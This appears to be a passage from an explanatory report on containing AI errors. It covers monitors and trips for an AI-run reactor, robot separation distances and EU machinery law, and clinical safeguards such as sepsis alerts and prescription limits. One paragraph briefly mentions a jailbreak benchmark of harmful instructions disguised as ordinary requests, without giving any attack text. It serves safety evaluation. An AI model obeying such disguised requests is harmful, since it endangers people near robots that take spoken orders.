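| Aircraft's position and angle within the planned range | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties, such as brightness, similar to the training data | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal activity similar to that during correct detections | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

On ordinary images, the position and image monitors rejected correct results almost as often as errors, so they did little better than chance. The image monitor did much better on badly degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of images, and this monitor rejected every one of them. The internal-activity monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

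### When most alarms are false

Suppose the reactor's AI chooses a wrong feed rate in 1 of every 1,000 cycles. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the good cycles, which would be far better than the runway monitors managed. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045.

Only about 1 in 22 of the monitor's alarms is real, because good cycles vastly outnumber bad ones. At one cycle a minute, the monitor raises about 30 alarms a day, of which 29 are false. It also misses about one error every two weeks. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise plant owners to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones.

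The alarms soon become a nuisance for operators. Spending ten minutes on each would take five hours a day, and more than 95 per cent of them would be false. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

Automatic switching avoids the distraction, but the loss from each switch then matters. If every alarm puts the old controller in charge for ten minutes at 100 litres an hour instead of 110, the plant loses about 50 litres a day, or 2 per cent of its output, which may be acceptable. But if an alarm shuts the reactor down and spoils a €5,000 batch, even one false alarm a day costs €1.8 million a year. An uncertain alarm should therefore trigger only a mild response, and the plant should save the shutdown for strong evidence, such as a measured temperature of 180 °C. Uncertain alarms should also not count towards the rule that leaves the backup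 in charge after its second takeover in a day, or the AI would typically be out of use within two hours.

Engineers can make the alarms more reliable by setting a stricter threshold, but this usually lets more errors through. If false alarms fell to 0.1 per cent of good cycles and the monitor still caught 95 per cent of the errors, nearly half of all alarms would be real. With the stricter threshold, though, the monitor would probably catch less than 95 per cent.

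Another method is to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in only 0.04 per cent of cases, and about 69 per cent of double alarms would be real. In practice, false alarms often share a cause, such as a week of unusual weather, so the real share would be lower. Waiting also uses up a minute, and this method would miss an error that lasts only one cycle.

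Engineers can learn more from the number of alarms than from any single alarm. If deposits raise the AI's error rate to 1 in 20, the monitor's alarms roughly triple, from 21 to 67 per 1,000 cycles, and about 71 per cent of them flag real errors. An engineer who plots the daily count would see the change within a day or two.

### How much time the trip has

Detection, the decision to act and the action itself all have to finish before the damage occurs. TR 5469 adds that a monitor of a slow-responding system must act while a safe state is still within reach. The reactor's trip acts at 180 °C, and heat damages the vessel from 200 °C. With the feed limits in place, the vessel heats up by at most 2 °C a minute. If the trip takes 1.5 minutes to take effect and the temperature then rises by another 6 °C, the peak is

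180 + (2 × 1.5) + 6 = 189 °C,

which leaves 11 degrees to spare.

Now suppose there is no limiter and the AI requests 170 litres an hour, which the pump can deliver. In the earlier example of weakened cooling, a feed of 110 heated the vessel by 2 °C a minute, and each additional litre an hour added 0.1 °C. A feed of 170 would then heat it by 8 °C a minute. If the overshoot grows in proportion, to 24 °C, the peak becomes

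180 + (8 × 1.5) + 24 = 216 °C.

The trip works as designed but comes too late. A faster trip would not be enough, because the vessel would reach 204 °C even with no delay. Lowering the threshold to 163 °C would keep the peak at 199 °C, but the threshold would then be only 13 degrees above the normal temperature, so ordinary fluctuations might cause needless shutdowns.

For a heating rate of *r* degrees a minute, the delay adds 1.5*r* and the overshoot adds 3*r*. The peak stays below 200 °C only if 4.5*r* is less than 20, so *r* must stay below about 4.4 °C a minute. The trip is therefore adequate only because the AI's commands are limited, and the limiter and the trip are not independent defences against a large overfeed. If the limiter fails, a working trip may not protect the vessel, and any calculation of the remaining risk has to account for this.

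The heating rate also determines how much operators can help. At 2 °C a minute, the vessel takes 15 minutes to go from 150 °C to 180 °C. A monitor that waits for a second alarm uses one of those minutes, and an operator who needs ten minutes to find the cause has perhaps four left to act. At 8 °C a minute, the vessel reaches 180 °C in less than four minutes, before the operator has found the cause. Operators can deal with drift much better because they have days to respond.

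### Choosing what takes over

CISA and its partners recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and that owners decide in advance what level of performance should trigger the switch. The reactor has four possible fallbacks, and each can be dangerous.

| Fallback | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last feed rate | A message from the AI arrives a few seconds late | The last rate was the mistake, or conditions change while the plant holds it |
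| Conventional control at 100 litres an hour | The AI has failed but the plant is healthy | Deposits have cut the jacket's capacity below 100, or both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
| Manual operation | Operators have time, reliable readings and recent practice | The vessel is heating quickly, or nobody on the shift has run it by hand for years |
| Shutdown, with the feed closed and the cooling on | The temperature is too high and most of the ingredient has reacted | Cooling stops the reaction with unreacted ingredient in the vessel, which can react all at once on restart |

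The system should hold the last value only for a short time, perhaps two minutes, and then drop the feed to a rate that is safe in all normal conditions. Holding the value longer is tempting because nothing appears to happen.

Conventional control is usually the best fallback for the reactor, but only if engineers keep it up to date. An old controller that has stood idle for three years may still have settings for a clean jacket. The controller should run in the background, calculating what it would do, so that engineers can check whether its outputs still make sense. When it takes over, it should move gradually from the current feed rate to its own, but make any necessary reduction at once.

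Shutdown postpones some hazards rather than removing them. The 2014 explosion at Moerdijk, for example, happened during a restart. After a trip, the reactor's operators therefore need to know how much unreacted ingredient is left before they warm the vessel again. Switching off is not a safe state for equipment that has to keep running, such as the cooling pump.

### An AI that decides when to reboot

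Some researchers want AI to choose the fallback as well. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a small industrial network against intruders. The network, built in software, had three supervisory computers and two controllers that each ran a water tank. Every 30 seconds, the agent received six counts of network traffic and could then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and login details, which removes the intruder but can interrupt operations.

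Le and Stadler collected about 14 days of traffic (40,000 intervals) and trained the agent in a simulation based on it. Their best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got and updates them every interval. Against three styles of attack, it performed almost as well as a defender that could see everything. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would seldom have.

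In training, a corrupted tank incurs a penalty of 10 points per interval and a reset incurs 3, so a reset is worthwhile within a single interval once the probability of corruption exceeds 30 per cent. The reset penalty is the same whatever state the tank is in, which is a reasonable simplification for a simulated water tank. In the reactor, however, rebooting the flow controller at 150 °C is a very different decision from rebooting it at 175 °C. The feed valve's behaviour during the reboot matters even more. If the valve closes, the reboot is probably harmless, but if it stays open, the vessel has no normal control until the controller returns.

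Every test run also included an attacker, so the experiments could not show how often the agent would reboot a healthy process. Real plants may go months without an intrusion, which would make the base-rate problem severe. Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial testbed.

For now, the reactor's owner could use the low-risk part of the method. Pogorelec suggests a screen that shows the estimated probability that an intruder has taken over each machine, which doesn't require an AI that can act. The next step might be to let an agent reset office-side computers but leave the controllers to people. If an agent ever gets permission to reboot the flow controller, a separate device should block the command unless the feed is closed and the temperature is normal.

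### How long plants can run by hand

Manual operation is the last resort if an incident disables both the AI and the conventional controller, but few organisations seem able to sustain it for long. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The article gives neither the survey's date nor its sample size, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication. The article also doesn't state how many of the other 85 per cent could run at reduced output.

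In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. Staffing such a plan for days is evidently harder than having one. The SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to fully remedy almost one in five. Full remediation includes work that can continue after production resumes, so not all of those plants were running by hand for a month. Still, two days of manual operation would be far too short for a serious incident.

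All these figures concern cyberattacks. If only the AI fails, the reactor can run on its old controller indefinitely, with somewhat lower output. But an owner who trusts the AI may stop maintaining that controller, and operators would then have to run the reactor by hand whenever the AI failed. CISA and its partners warn that operators' skills fade too. At the Yokkaichi plant, where the AI has been in routine use for years, some of the newer staff may never have set the valves by hand during real operation.

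A plant can make manual operation easier by requiring less output from it than from the AI. In an emergency, the reactor's operators could set the feed to a fixed 60 litres an hour, a rate that even a badly fouled jacket can handle, and watch one temperature on a gauge that works without the control system. A tired operator on the third night could probably still do that safely, though the plant would make little more than half its usual product.

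## Protecting people near AI-controlled machines

Protecting people near moving machines depends mostly on distance, speed and force, because nobody nearby has time to take over when something goes wrong. A robot arm moving at 1 metre a second can hit someone half a metre away in half a second, whereas the operators of a slow chemical reactor have minutes to respond to a fault.

In a hypothetical factory, a robot arm picks metal parts from a bin and puts them on a conveyor. An AI plans each movement from camera images and may choose a path that nobody has seen before. A worker comes up to the arm 20 times an hour to change bins or clear a jam.

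### Fences, scanners, force limits and AI vision

The main standard for robot installations is ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It covers measures such as fences, limits on motion and minimum separation distances.

| Measure | How it protects the worker | Is the AI outside the safety function? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Keeps people out, and stops the arm when someone opens the gate | Yes | Takes up space and halts production at every visit |
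| Safety-rated laser scanner | Slows or stops the arm when anything comes too close | Yes, if the AI cannot change the scanner's settings | Stops for pallets as well as people |
| Limits on force and speed | Keep a collision too gentle to injure | Yes, if the robot's safety controller enforces them | Slow work, and no protection from sharp parts |
| AI vision that detects people | Slows or stops the arm when the AI recognises a person | No | A person whom the AI misses has no protection |

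The fence requires the fewest assumptions about the AI. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop after the gate opens, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second gets 0.64 metres past the gate in that time. So the gate has to be at least that far from anywhere the arm can reach, with extra room for an outstretched hand. The AI must also be unable to restart the arm, because the worker may have closed the gate from the inside. Putting the restart button outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell, solves most of this problem.

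The safe force limit for a robot arm depends on what the arm is holding. A padded arm that gently pushes someone may do no harm, but the same push can cut them if the arm is holding a sheet of steel. If the AI chooses which parts to pick up, engineers have to restrict which parts it can choose as well as the force.

AI vision can tell a person from a pallet and can see a hand reaching over a scanner's beam. But if its output decides whether the arm stops, it belongs at usage level A1, the most critical. As with the reactor's trip, a safer arrangement lets the AI act early, by slowing the arm or planning a path away from the worker, and leaves the final stop to the scanner. The arm then stops less often, and an error by the AI causes only delay. The arrangement fails if someone later lets the AI overrule the scanner when it classifies an obstacle as a pallet. Factories will be tempted to do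 this because needless stops for pallets are the scanner's main drawback.

How reliable each safety measure must be now depends more on the application. Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the safety-scanner maker SICK, the previous edition of the robot standard often required level d regardless of the robot, whereas the new one sets a level for each function based on the risk assessment. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, adds that very weak robots now have a separate class, usually with level b, but expects the vast majority of robots to remain in the stricter class.

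Regulators still disagree about how far sensors can replace fences. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the machinery risk standard, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued that this appears incompatible with a requirement for physical barriers in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Some participants replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group agreed that the draft needed improvement. A factory that plans to replace a fence with a sensor should therefore check which kind of hazard the fence protects against.

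### How far away the worker has to be

A scanner has to stop the arm before the arm and the worker meet. The rules for this, called speed and separation monitoring, used to be in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Its contents are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. For constant speeds, the *protective separation distance* is

*S* = *v*h(*t*r + *t*s) + *v*r*t*r + *d*s + *A*.

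The first term is how far the person walks, at speed *v*h, while the system reacts (*t*r) and the robot stops (*t*s). The second is how far the robot travels, at speed *v*r, before it begins to brake. The third, *d*s, is its stopping distance. *A* combines allowances for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and the allowances total 0.30 metres. The distance is

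1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

If an AI must analyse camera images first, adding 0.2 seconds, the distance grows to 1.71 metres. The table also shows both systems at half the robot speed, assuming the arm brakes at a constant rate.

| Part of the distance | Scanner, arm at 1.0 m/s | AI vision, arm at 1.0 m/s | Scanner, arm at 0.5 m/s | AI vision, arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
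| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 0.40 m | 0.72 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Total** | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** | **0.79 m** | **1.21 m** |

The worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second, so the extra 0.2 seconds adds 0.52 metres to the separation distance. This increases the radius of the circle from 1.19 to 1.71 metres, which about doubles the floor area it covers. The AI system has to run the arm at half speed to use about as little space as the scanner does with the arm at full speed.

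A scanner that sweeps a plane at shin height doesn't detect an arm stretched over that plane, so it may need a much larger intrusion allowance than an overhead camera. If that raised the scanner's total allowances to 1 metre, its required distance would be 1.89 metres, more than the camera's.

An AI planner affects the safe-distance calculation even if it doesn't help detect people. A robot arm takes longer to stop when stretched out with a heavy part than when folded and empty, and the AI may choose either posture. Engineers therefore have to measure the stopping distance in the worst posture the AI could choose, or restrict the postures. If the system uses AI vision, the calculation also has to use the longest possible reaction time, not the average. A simple timer outside the AI can enforce this limit by stopping the arm whenever a result arrives late.

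The formula gives a safe distance only if people behave as assumed. For someone running at 3 metres a second, the safe distance would be 1.75 metres even with the fast scanner.

### Why a high detection score is not enough

Developers usually report how well a vision model finds people in a set of test images. For a worker near the machine, only missed detections matter, but common scores also reflect false alarms and how precisely the model outlines each person. A developer can therefore improve the score by stopping the model from mistaking coat racks for people, without reducing the number of people it misses.

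A high average detection rate can also hide failures in the most dangerous cases. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures of people, 50 of which show someone crouching. The model misses 40 of those 50 and 60 of the other 9,950. It detects 99 per cent of people overall but misses four out of five who are crouching. Workers crouch beside this robot to clear jams, so these misses are especially dangerous. Workers who are lying down, carrying a large box or wearing unusual protective clothing are also likely to be rare in the training data.

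Taking many pictures a second helps less than it might seem, because a worker who stays in the same crouch under the same lamp looks almost the same in the next picture. If a model misses 1 per cent of pictures, and a miss is followed by another miss 90 per cent of the time, the chance of three misses in a row is about 1 in 120, compared with one in a million if the misses were random. At ten pictures a second, each extra miss lets the arm and the worker get 0.26 metres closer, which uses up nearly all of the 0.30-metre allowance. If the misses continue for a second, the arm and the worker get 2.6 metres closer, which is more than the whole separation distance.

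A safety function must also meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. For performance level d, the limit is less than one in a million hours. With 20 approaches an hour, an AI that failed to detect the worker on 1 approach in 10,000 would do so every 500 hours on average, or 2,000 times the limit. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly cover equipment faults, and a model can miss someone while all the equipment works correctly. For the same reason, running a vision model on a computer that meets level d is not evidence that the model detects crouching people.

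There seems to be little public evidence on how often AI vision misses people near industrial robots. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for detection rates measured per approach to the robot rather than per image, with separate figures for each posture, type of clothing and lighting condition. The lowest rate is more informative than the average. A certificate helps only if it covers the detection of people under the factory's conditions, not just the camera's electronics or the computer.

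### Robots that fall when they lose power

A fixed arm can brake, switch off its motors and stay where it is, but a humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a robot 1.8 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second. It could land on anyone within 1.8 metres of its feet, so a separation distance of 1.19 or even 1.71 metres would not be enough.

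Existing rules, such as the European Union's Machinery Regulation, rely heavily on machines being able to switch off. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy to its moving parts. If it loses power, no part of it, nor anything it is holding, may fall. It must also be stable enough not to overturn. The regulation does allow some flexibility, and manufacturers of humanoid robots will probably need all of it. The power may stay on during an operational stop if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements. Where the state of the art can't meet an objective, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

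When a person approaches, the robot can stand still with its balance control running. It can also kneel or sit before switching off, but this takes time and may be impossible if the fault is in a leg. Either way, people's safety depends partly on the software that keeps the robot upright. If that software is a learned model, engineers face the same difficulty verifying it as they do with AI vision. They can avoid this difficulty by placing a fence far enough from the robot to contain a fall or, if the floor is flat, by replacing the legs with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power.

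No published ISO standard yet covers self-balancing robots in industrial settings. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the existing one on driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard on service robots doesn't apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover self-balancing industrial robots, including legged and wheeled ones. It was still a committee draft under review in June 2026, according to ISO. DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard.

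### Task success at Mercedes-Benz

Factories are already trying out humanoids. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presented as the company's most capable model for controlling robots, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

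This is an impressive result for a humanoid on a real production line, but it measures whether brackets ended up in the right place, not whether the robot endangered anyone. Suppose the robot made 1,000 attempts and failed 40 times, each time by harmlessly putting a bracket in the wrong slot. The success rate would be the same even if the robot had swung an arm through an occupied walkway during one of the 960 successes. As 凤凰网 notes, DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the tasks took or the pace of the line, so the figure also doesn't show how rare a problem the trial could have revealed.

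A safety assessor would want to know how many hours the robot worked with people nearby, how close they came, and what the robot does when its battery or a joint fails. The assessor would also need a count of falls, dropped parts and protective stops. If the robot worked behind a fence, the trial could still be good evidence of productivity, but it would provide little evidence about working beside people.

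DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the one that controlled the robot's arms, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. This result is relevant to robots that take spoken orders, but it does not indicate whether a robot would notice a worker crouching behind a bin.

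### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which sets general rules for high-risk AI systems, and its Machinery Regulation both apply to AI that protects people from machines. Without a 2026 amendment, machinery would have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation and leaves only a few articles of the AI Act directly applicable.

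| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply within the Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission still has to write the requirements due in 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI affected. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can use standards recognised under the AI Act to support a claim of conformity.

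The Machinery Regulation already has its own rules for learning systems. Its strictest list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The European Commission confirmed in April 2026 that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must be involved for products on this list. Guidance endorsed in November 2025 and collected in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits this assessment to the built-in learning system. The manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the rest of the machine.

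An ordinary laser scanner is on a less strict list, so its manufacturer can declare conformity without a notified body if it fully applies recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. This gives the factory another reason to use a scanner to trigger the final stop.

The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions and cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. Neither the machine nor its operators may make potentially dangerous changes to settings or rules, even while the machine is learning. An AI camera could therefore learn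 to recognise new overalls on site only if no update could make it worse at detecting people, which would be very hard to show.

It is less clear whether a model that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation doesn't define the term and that most machine learning models in use adapt only during training. The Commission is preparing a guide, but it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had still not fully approved the text on AI safety functions in October 2026. A manufacturer of AI vision systems would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body, because switching to one late could delay a product by months.

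Under the amended AI Act, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance. The planner that moves the arm would seem to fall outside this definition while it works behind a fence, because its worst mistake can't reach anyone. If the factory removed the fence and relied on the planner to avoid people, the same software would probably be a safety component. Classification as high-risk also depends on whether the product needs a third-party assessment. Before removing the fence, the factory should settle with the manufacturer whether the planner would be a safety component and whether the product needs that assessment.

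## Containing AI errors in clinical work

Hospitals often have no safe state to fall back on when an AI fails, because giving a drug, withholding it and waiting for another test can each harm the patient. A factory can stop a robot arm and lose a few minutes of production, but if a ward waits for a failed AI to come back before giving antibiotics, the infection continues. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality.

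A hospital can't assume that leaving AI out is the cautious choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

The last check is also different. The reactor's AI has a trip behind it that compares a temperature with 180 °C, but no device can check a patient against one number and undo a wrong injection. In clinical work, the last check is usually a clinician, often one with many other patients.

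### The order of controls in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lists three kinds of risk control for manufacturers in order of priority. The first is inherently safe design and manufacture, the second is protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and the third is information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users. ISO 12100 uses essentially the same order for machinery.

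A hypothetical hospital uses an AI to draft medication orders. A safe design might exclude every drug for which a wrong dose can kill within minutes. Separate software that rejects any dose above a maximum would be a protective measure. A notice telling doctors to check each draft would be information for safety.

Approval by a doctor is harder to rank. It ranks lowest among the safeguards if the screen only advises checking. If the system holds each order until a pharmacist has entered the patient's weight from the ward's own scales, the check is closer to a protective measure, although it still depends on what the pharmacist notices.

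ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new hazards. If a residual risk is unacceptable and further control is not practicable, they may weigh it against the medical benefit. Both provisions suit medicine, where withholding treatment can do harm. The standard is written for manufacturers, but hospitals can use the same order of controls because they choose the wards, patients and settings for a product.

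### Five ways to contain a clinical AI

| Measure | In the order-drafting AI | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict patients and tasks | Repeat orders for adults with healthy kidneys | Patients whose records are wrong or out of date |
| Restrict permitted actions | Drafts from a list of 50 drugs, with no power to stop a treatment | A wrong choice from the list |
| Enforce dose and interaction limits outside the model | Software rejects excessive doses and dangerous combinations | A permitted dose that is wrong for this patient |
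| Hold orders until someone confirms them | Nothing reaches the pharmacy without a signature | Errors that the reviewer misses |
| Keep the normal route open | Doctors can order without the AI, and nurses keep up their usual checks | Patients whom staff overlook because the AI raised no concern |

Software that limits doses needs data that the AI did not produce. If the AI misreads a weight of 50 kg as 80 kg and the limiting software uses the same figure, the software will allow an overdose. It has to check how often the patient takes a drug as well as the size of each dose. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same tablet every day can kill them.

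Blocking a prescription can leave a patient untreated, whereas blocking a request for more feed in a reactor only reduces output. In a 2010 trial, Strom and colleagues tested an almost absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of the blocks, compared with about 14 per cent of alerts in the control group. But the block delayed urgent treatment for four patients, and the trial ended early. It therefore seems sensible to reserve absolute blocks for orders that no patient should receive. For other orders, a second clinician should be able to override the block quickly and record why.

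Leaving the old order form on the screen is not enough to keep the normal route open. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images from 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening, but it suggests that clinicians can take the absence of an AI prompt as reassurance.

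### Ten thousand drafted orders

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of the dangerous orders let 30 through. If the hospital adds fixed limits that block 80 of the 100 before review, and the reviewers still catch 70 per cent of the remaining 20, 6 get through.

The second figure is probably too optimistic. Fixed limits block the errors that are easiest to define, such as a tenfold overdose, and many of these are also the easiest for people to spot. If 80 of 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle, reviewers who catch 70 per cent overall might catch 62 of the obvious errors and only 8 of the subtle ones. Once the limits have removed the obvious errors, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, would catch 40 per cent of the rest.

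| Arrangement | Dangerous orders that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone, catching 70% | 30 |
| Limits alone | 20 |
| Limits, then reviewers who catch 70% of the rest | 6 |
| Limits, then reviewers who catch 40% of the rest | 12 |
| Limits, then reviewers who have relaxed and catch 20% | 16 |

The limits are still well worth having, since even the figure in the last row is about half that in the first. But they make the review less valuable. Reviewers now read 9,920 orders to catch 8 errors, or one for every 1,240 orders, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. A hospital that tests its reviewers before installing the limits, then multiplies their failure rate by that of the limits, will overestimate its safety.

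### Insulin pumps, sepsis alerts and acne prescriptions

Three systems already in use rely on different measures.

| | Automated insulin delivery | Sepsis alerts | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Adjusts a dose every few minutes | Warns staff | Issues a prescription |
| Main containment | Limits on insulin delivery | Staff decide on treatment | Short list of drugs |
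| When the software is silent | The pump returns to a preset rate | Staff look for sepsis as before | The patient sees a clinician |
| Main remaining danger | A false glucose reading or a blocked tube | Missed patients and ignored alerts | A wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable patient |

In automated insulin delivery, a controller uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust a pump worn by a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness, while several hours without any can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone with type 1 diabetes. Stopping the pump is therefore safe only for a while. The controller reduces or suspends delivery when it predicts low glucose, and if it loses the sensor's signal, the pump typically returns to the background rate set by the patient's clinic. Insulin keeps working for hours, so the controller also has to account for earlier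 doses.

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve these adjustments one by one, so safety depends on the limits instead. In a six-month trial of 168 people (Brown and colleagues, 2019), users of one such system went from spending 61 per cent of their time in the target glucose range to 71 per cent, while the control group stayed at 59 per cent. Many of these controllers use conventional control methods rather than learned models, so their record is better evidence for bounded control than for AI.

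Sepsis alerts leave every decision to staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of a sepsis-alert model from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A 2021 validation covering 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez summarises, found that the model identified 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed how often the model was wrong, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

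The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They measured how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the first version in the 2021 study. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model still has the same base-rate problem as the reactor's monitor, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

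The results also show why each hospital has to test the model itself. The score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could miss many patients or give staff too many alerts at another. At the University of Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score without one, so staff had to rely on their usual process for these patients.

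Better predictions help patients only if someone acts on them sooner. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a randomised trial of machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. Staff liked the alerts and kept using them, but the share of patients who received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspected sepsis was 39.0 per cent with the alerts and 38.9 per cent without them. Other trials had better results. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describes one in a Thai hospital in which the share treated within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, and another in which an alert cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the latter trial, the system also notified a pharmacist automatically, which may have mattered as much as the prediction because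 it gave a particular person the job of responding.

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI software from Nolla Health decides on and issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the state added two other AI pilots that month, covering prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

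The stages are less strict than they sound. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 167. That assurance would be far too weak for a drug such as methotrexate. It is easier to accept here because most mistakes with a skin cream cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, and leave time for a later review to correct them. The drug list therefore limits the risk more than the physicians' checks do, but it does not protect against errors involving an allergy, a pregnancy or a rash that isn't acne.

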